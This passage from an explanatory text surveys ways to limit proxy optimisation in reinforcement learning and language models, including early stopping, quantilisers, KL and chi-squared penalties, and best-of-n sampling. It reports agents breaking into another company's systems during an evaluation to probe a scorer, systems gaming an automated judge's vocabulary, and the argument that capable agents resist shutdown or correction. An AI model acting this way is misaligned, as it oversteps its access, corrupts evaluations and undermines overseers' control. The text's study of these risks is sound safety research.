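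Eysenbach and Levine (2021) study a very common form of regularisation, which adds a bonus for the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. They prove that this bonus makes the policy robust to a particular set of changes in the reward. For changes in the dynamics, the bonus gives a lower limit on the worst-case result, but only after the designer has replaced the reward with its logarithm and added a term for unpredictable transitions. Developers who use the bonus for other reasons also get some robustness, but the mathematics determines which changes it covers, and these may not be the ones that worry a designer.

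### Actions that also gather information

Brainard's bank treats its uncertainty as fixed, but it can also learn something from each rate change about how strongly interest rates affect the economy. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet engineer, introduced the term *dual control* around 1960 for problems in which an action both steers a system and reveals how it behaves.

Suppose inflation is on target this year, and the bank expects a gap of 2 points next year. Under Brainard's rule, it does nothing now and raises the rate by 1.6 points next year, which leaves an average squared gap of 0.80. If it raised the rate by 0.4 points now, it would miss this year's target by an average squared gap of 1.25 × 0.4² = 0.20. If it could measure the effect exactly, it would learn b and could close next year's gap completely.

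Real measurements are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of s, and b and the noise are normally distributed, an action of size u leaves the bank with a variance for b of

1/(1/σ² + u²/s²)

With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the bank must raise the rate by 0.8 points to halve the variance. That adds 0.80 to this year's average squared gap, as much as the squared gap it expected next year. The experiment would be worthwhile only if the bank could use what it learned many times.

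Caution conflicts with experimentation because small actions reveal little about the environment. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* calculates the best balance between them in a model where the central bank and the public both learn. The best policy is usually still less aggressive than one that ignores uncertainty. Planners can rarely calculate it exactly in larger problems, because they must work out how each action might change their future beliefs.

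Simpler methods in reinforcement learning include *Thompson sampling*, in which the program draws one model at random from those that fit the data and acts as if it were true, so it tries different plausible models over time. Others are deliberately optimistic and try actions that might turn out very well. This is the opposite of what MOPO does, and it makes sense when mistakes do little harm and the program will learn from the result.

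In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024) argue that a program should be optimistic about rewards and dynamics together. Suppose a distant fishing ground has either calm seas and few fish or rough seas and many fish. A program that is optimistic about each separately will plan for calm seas and many fish, which never occur together. Their method learns how the next state and the reward vary together, then prefers plausible outcomes with high rewards. In simulated robot tasks, it matched or beat earlier methods on standard tests and learned much faster where rewards were rare, movement was penalised or useful areas were hard to find.

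An agent that doesn't know how it will be scored can also gain from an action that earns nothing but reveals what scores well, because it can use that information to choose later actions. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

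## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

The fishery manager who ignored the seabirds helped the community at first, and did harm only because the catch kept rising. A designer who can't repair a proxy can still gain from it by stopping in time, or by staying close to behaviour that people already trust. But the proxy score keeps rising after progress towards the goal has started to fall, so the designer can't tell from the score alone when to stop.

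### Early stopping

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy. As in their polytope account, the proxy and the goal are directions in the space of occupancy measures. The rule requires the designer to supply a bound θ on the angle between them.

Suppose the next change of policy is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The goal's direction could lie up to θ further away, so the change might be at an angle of φ + θ to the goal. If that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the goal might fall. The proxy's gain per unit of distance equals the proxy's length times cos φ, so the sum exceeds 90 degrees when

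proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy

The rule is to stop before the first step for which this holds.

In the earlier example with a northern and a southern fishing ground, the proxy and the goal are 60 degrees apart and the proxy's length is 1.41 (counting only the directions in which policies can move). The threshold is therefore 0.87 × 1.41 = 1.22. While the manager shifts probability from closing both grounds to opening the northern one, the proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance. Once the probability of closing reaches zero, the gain drops to 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the manager stops. The goal reaches its maximum of 1.33 at this point.

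A manager who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would have used a threshold of 0.48 and kept optimising the proxy until the goal returned to its starting value of 1.00.

The rule allows for every goal within the angle, so it often stops too early for the true goal. If the proxy in this example had been exactly right, stopping would have given a value of 1.67 instead of 2.00.

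Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the environments where they had found drops in the goal. It prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the goal.

Karwowski and colleagues sampled the goals themselves, so they could calculate the angle between each proxy and the true goal. A real designer has to estimate that angle, for instance by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. If the true angle is larger than the bound used in the stopping rule, the final policy can be as bad as one trained without any stopping rule. The researchers recommend stopping early mainly where avoiding a drop in true reward is essential.

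### Quantilisers

An agent can also limit its optimisation by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed this in a paper on *quantilisers*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement's example is a program told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

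A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as experienced managers' past plans. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. With 1,000 past plans and q = 0.1, it picks from the 100 with the highest scores.

This limits the harm even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, and h(a) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantiliser removes all actions outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action's probability can therefore exceed D(a)/q, and

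expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q

The right-hand side is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so at q = 0.1 the quantiliser does at most ten times as much harm on average. If the managers' plans destroy the stock 1 time in 10,000, the quantiliser's plans will do so at most 1 time in 1,000. The risk reaches 1 in 1,000 only if all the destructive plans are in the top tenth by proxy score. An ordinary optimiser would pick a destructive plan every time if that plan had the highest score.

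A smaller q gives a higher proxy score but a weaker guarantee. Suppose scores under the trusted distribution are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The goal is the proxy score minus the harm, and the harm averages 0.02.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average harm | Lowest possible average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
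| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20 | −16.6 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less to the score than the previous cut. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, compares quantilising with imitation and full optimisation. In one of its cases, quantilising is best if some fairly common actions do much better than the average action, and imitation is best otherwise.

The guarantee applies to whole plans. If an agent quantilises ten successive actions separately at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

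### KL penalties and best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. They maximise

average proxy score − β × KL divergence

The best policy by this measure multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average score rises by 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/(2β²). Halving β therefore doubles the gain in score but quadruples the divergence.

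Best-of-n sampling limits optimisation pressure through n, the number of answers sampled. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is in general an upper limit. Best-of-n also shares the quantiliser's guarantee. No answer can become more than n times as likely, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing it.

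The table compares the methods for normally distributed scores.

| Method | KL divergence | Average proxy score | Largest possible increase in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 10 times |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | No limit |

For a given divergence, a KL penalty gives the highest average score, but it controls rare disasters poorly because it limits divergence only on average. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 can give an 18% chance to an event that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. With a quantiliser at q = 0.1, the chance would be at most 1 in 100,000.

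A small divergence can also be enough to exploit a flaw that is already common. If a tenth of the reference policy's answers use phrases that the proxy overrates, making every answer use them requires a divergence of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3. In a case Wahi describes, a changed prompt led a system to use an automated judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised its pass rate with that judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its real task. Limiting the length of prompt edits may not prevent this, since one added line can change behaviour greatly.

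As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, there is usually a best number of answers to choose from. Suppose the proxy ranks an answer above a share u of all answers, and the answer's goal value is u − u¹⁰⁰. Higher-ranked answers are then better, except near the very top, where the ranking mostly reflects the proxy's mistakes. The average goal value under best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100)

This is 0.49 for a single answer, peaks at 0.82 for the best of 10, returns to 0.49 for the best of 100 and falls to 0.09 for the best of 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives general conditions for the peak, which it calls the *hacking threshold*, in best-of-n and two related methods. The conditions contain the true reward, so a developer who has only the proxy cannot solve them.

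Adding random noise to the selection makes the number of answers, n, matter less. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a method of this kind for a proxy whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of s. Without noise, best-of-n picks answers with ever larger errors as n grows. With noise, the average error settles at s²/σ, where σ sets the amount of noise. If s = 1 and σ = 0.5, it settles at 2, and the chosen answer still scores at least as high as an ordinary answer 92% of the time. However, the amount of noise has to be set in advance, and too much makes a good proxy less useful.

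### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if very large errors in the proxy are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy scores while their KL divergence from the reference policy stays close to zero. If the goal has a light tail, these policies do hardly any better on the goal than the reference policy.

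These policies behave normally nearly all the time but rarely produce something with an enormous error. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. Scores above t average 1.5t, so the change adds about 15 to the average score whatever t is.

| Score t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL divergence |
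|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The divergence shrinks because the policy has to change its behaviour less and less often. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain of 15 would require a divergence of at least 15²/2 = 112.5.

The result is better for light tails, much as it was for simple selection. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal is unbounded above, then weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit.

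They also checked whether the scores from real reward models are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two openly available reward models, and 16,000 answers from a language model with the larger of the two. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. Outputting their best string 1% of the time would have added about 13 to the KL divergence but less than 0.03 to the average score, so it was useless for this kind of exploitation. A stronger search might still find a more exploitable string.

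The theorem also does not show that training would find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training, the divergence and the proxy score would probably both keep rising instead. They think failure is more likely when a developer caps the divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then raise its score only by making its rare errors more extreme or by giving up quality elsewhere.

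Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new gap between the proxy and the true objective. For example, a trading program would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the range, so maximising the reward would not favour the smaller loss.

The reward models have light tails, but independent light-tailed errors cannot produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed in 2022. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent in practice, because whatever earns an answer an undeservedly high score also tends to make it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

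### Staying close to an imitator

Even a strict limit protects people only if the reference policy is safe. For a language model, the reference is usually a program trained to predict what people would write, and its predictions can differ from what they would actually write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can make a KL penalty ineffective.

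An imitator that has never seen people in some situation can't be sure what they would do there. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to an action that no person would ever take. By the usual measure it is still an excellent imitator, since the KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has an infinite divergence from the people, because it takes the action 1% of the time and they never do. An agent that always takes the action diverges from the imitator by only ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

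Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts whatever earns the most reward. If describing the event and the search for reward takes 100 extra bits, the imitator gives the second program at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the first. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so the data can't change this ratio. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues only reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats.

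This limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime. An allowance of 0.001 per action adds up to 1,000 over a million actions, far more than the agent would need. More training data hardly helps, because it only rules out events that have already happened. As data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

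Other measures of distance may do no better. If total variation were limited to 0.01, the agent could still do anything 1% of the time, even if the imitator were perfect.

The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer could run and an agent capable enough to find the reward-maximising plan. To see whether the problem appears in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, with a KL penalty. The original model tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. The researchers call the result bad but not catastrophic, and note that it doesn't confirm every step of the theory, in particular the claim that high-reward policies are simple.

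Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain instead of hedging between possibilities. This resembles the pessimistic agent with a mentor in "Acting cautiously when the model is uncertain", and is just as far from practical. Quantilisers have the same weakness when their trusted distribution comes from a learned imitator. A quantiliser's expected harm is then limited only to 1/q times the imitator's, which may be unknown.

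### Comparing the states that policies reach

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a penalty that depends on how good the proxy is. The penalty builds on their definition of reward hacking, described earlier, and requires only that the proxy correlates with the goal across the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy can then be split into two parts:

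proxy = r × goal + √(1 − r²) × w

Here w is the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the goal, also with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new policy visits each state-action pair more or less often than the reference policy did. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average, under the reference policy, of (new frequency/old frequency − 1)². By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), changing the policy can raise the average of w by at most √χ². Solving for the goal gives the guarantee:

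gain in goal ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]/r

With a correlation of 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. The table gives three invented stages of training.

| χ² | Gain in proxy | Deduction | Guaranteed gain in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | None |

A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and √(1 − r²) is the sine of the same angle, so this condition has the same form as the one for early stopping. The proxy has to rise fast enough relative to the distance travelled. But here the angle gives more weight to situations that the reference policy visits often, which answers the earlier objection to weighting all states and actions equally. The designer can also estimate r by measuring the goal on ordinary behaviour, without trying any dangerous policy.

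Unlike the usual penalty, this one compares the states that policies reach as well as the actions they take in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a diabetic's insulin and whose proxy penalises cost. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Chi-squared divergence also penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL divergence does. An action that becomes 1,000 times as likely is averaged in as ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 in the KL divergence, but as 999 in the chi-squared divergence.

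Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks, three of them based on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations by Pan and colleagues. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
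| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to a policy worse than the reference. The new penalty beat the usual one on all five tasks, by a wide margin on insulin and by very little on the language model. A chatbot's answer counts as a single action, so comparing states makes no difference there, and the only change that matters is from KL to chi-squared. On the pandemic task, the new penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement from training on the goal.

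These figures use the strength of each penalty that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not identify without access to the goal. The comparison is still informative because chi-squared and state-based penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths. The language-model task used a larger reward model in place of the goal, so its result has the same limitation as the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

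A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), keeps this definition and designs for the worst case, which is the least favourable reward consistent with the correlation.

### The case for a general limit

All these methods need some information about the goal: an angle, a correlation, or a distribution known to be safe. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI systems can't obtain enough of this information, so they should accept a principled limit on how far they optimise these systems.

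Maier and colleagues begin their argument with two sources of error. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its stated objective, because the system can represent only some policies, the data are finite and the search stops before it finds the optimum. The stated objective also never fully captures what the developer wants. They argue that unless someone can describe these gaps mathematically, developers can't distinguish them from gaps that lead to disaster under strong optimisation. They think it is plausible that, by default, performance on the goal falls as the proxy rises.

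They add that a capable agent pursuing almost any objective has reason to resist being switched off or corrected, since either would lower its score. Passing the breaking point could then be irreversible. Because nobody can locate that point in advance, they conclude that developers need to limit optimisation before reaching it.

The claim about the default is the weakest step, because being unable to rule out a disastrous gap doesn't make one likely. Karwowski and colleagues found drops in about a fifth of their cases, although results from their random rewards may be weak evidence about general-purpose systems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted-attribute theorem supports the claim better, if its assumptions about competing attributes and endless optimisation hold. One of the errors Maier and colleagues list, a search that stops short of the optimum, can even be protective because it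 optimises the proxy less hard, which is how early stopping works.

Critics of such limits can also point out that early stopping lost some of the reward in the tests, even with the correct angle. If developers don't know the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm, they can't tell whether a limit is too loose to help or so tight that it loses most of the benefit.

That uncertainty can count for or against a limit, depending on whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose another round of optimisation adds 1 unit of value if it is safe and permanently loses L units if it is not. The round is worth doing only if the chance of a loss is below 1/(1 + L), which is 9% for a loss of 10 and 0.1% for a loss of 1,000. If the developer can undo the change, L is small and trial and error works well. For example, a developer who finds that the best of 100 answers is worse than the best of 10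 can go back to 10. The argument for a limit is much stronger where damage is permanent and the warning comes late, as it did in the fishery under a fixed quota.

A limit also needs a unit, and the obvious ones can mislead. A policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy can still exploit a heavy-tailed error, while a large divergence may be harmless if the proxy is accurate in the situations the policy reaches. The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues is better in this respect because it allows more optimisation when the proxy is better. But it uses the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite for any policy that does something the reference policy never does, so it doesn't cover such a policy, however good. A limit of this kind therefore rules out much of what developers want from a system built to find treatments or proofs that nobody has thought of.
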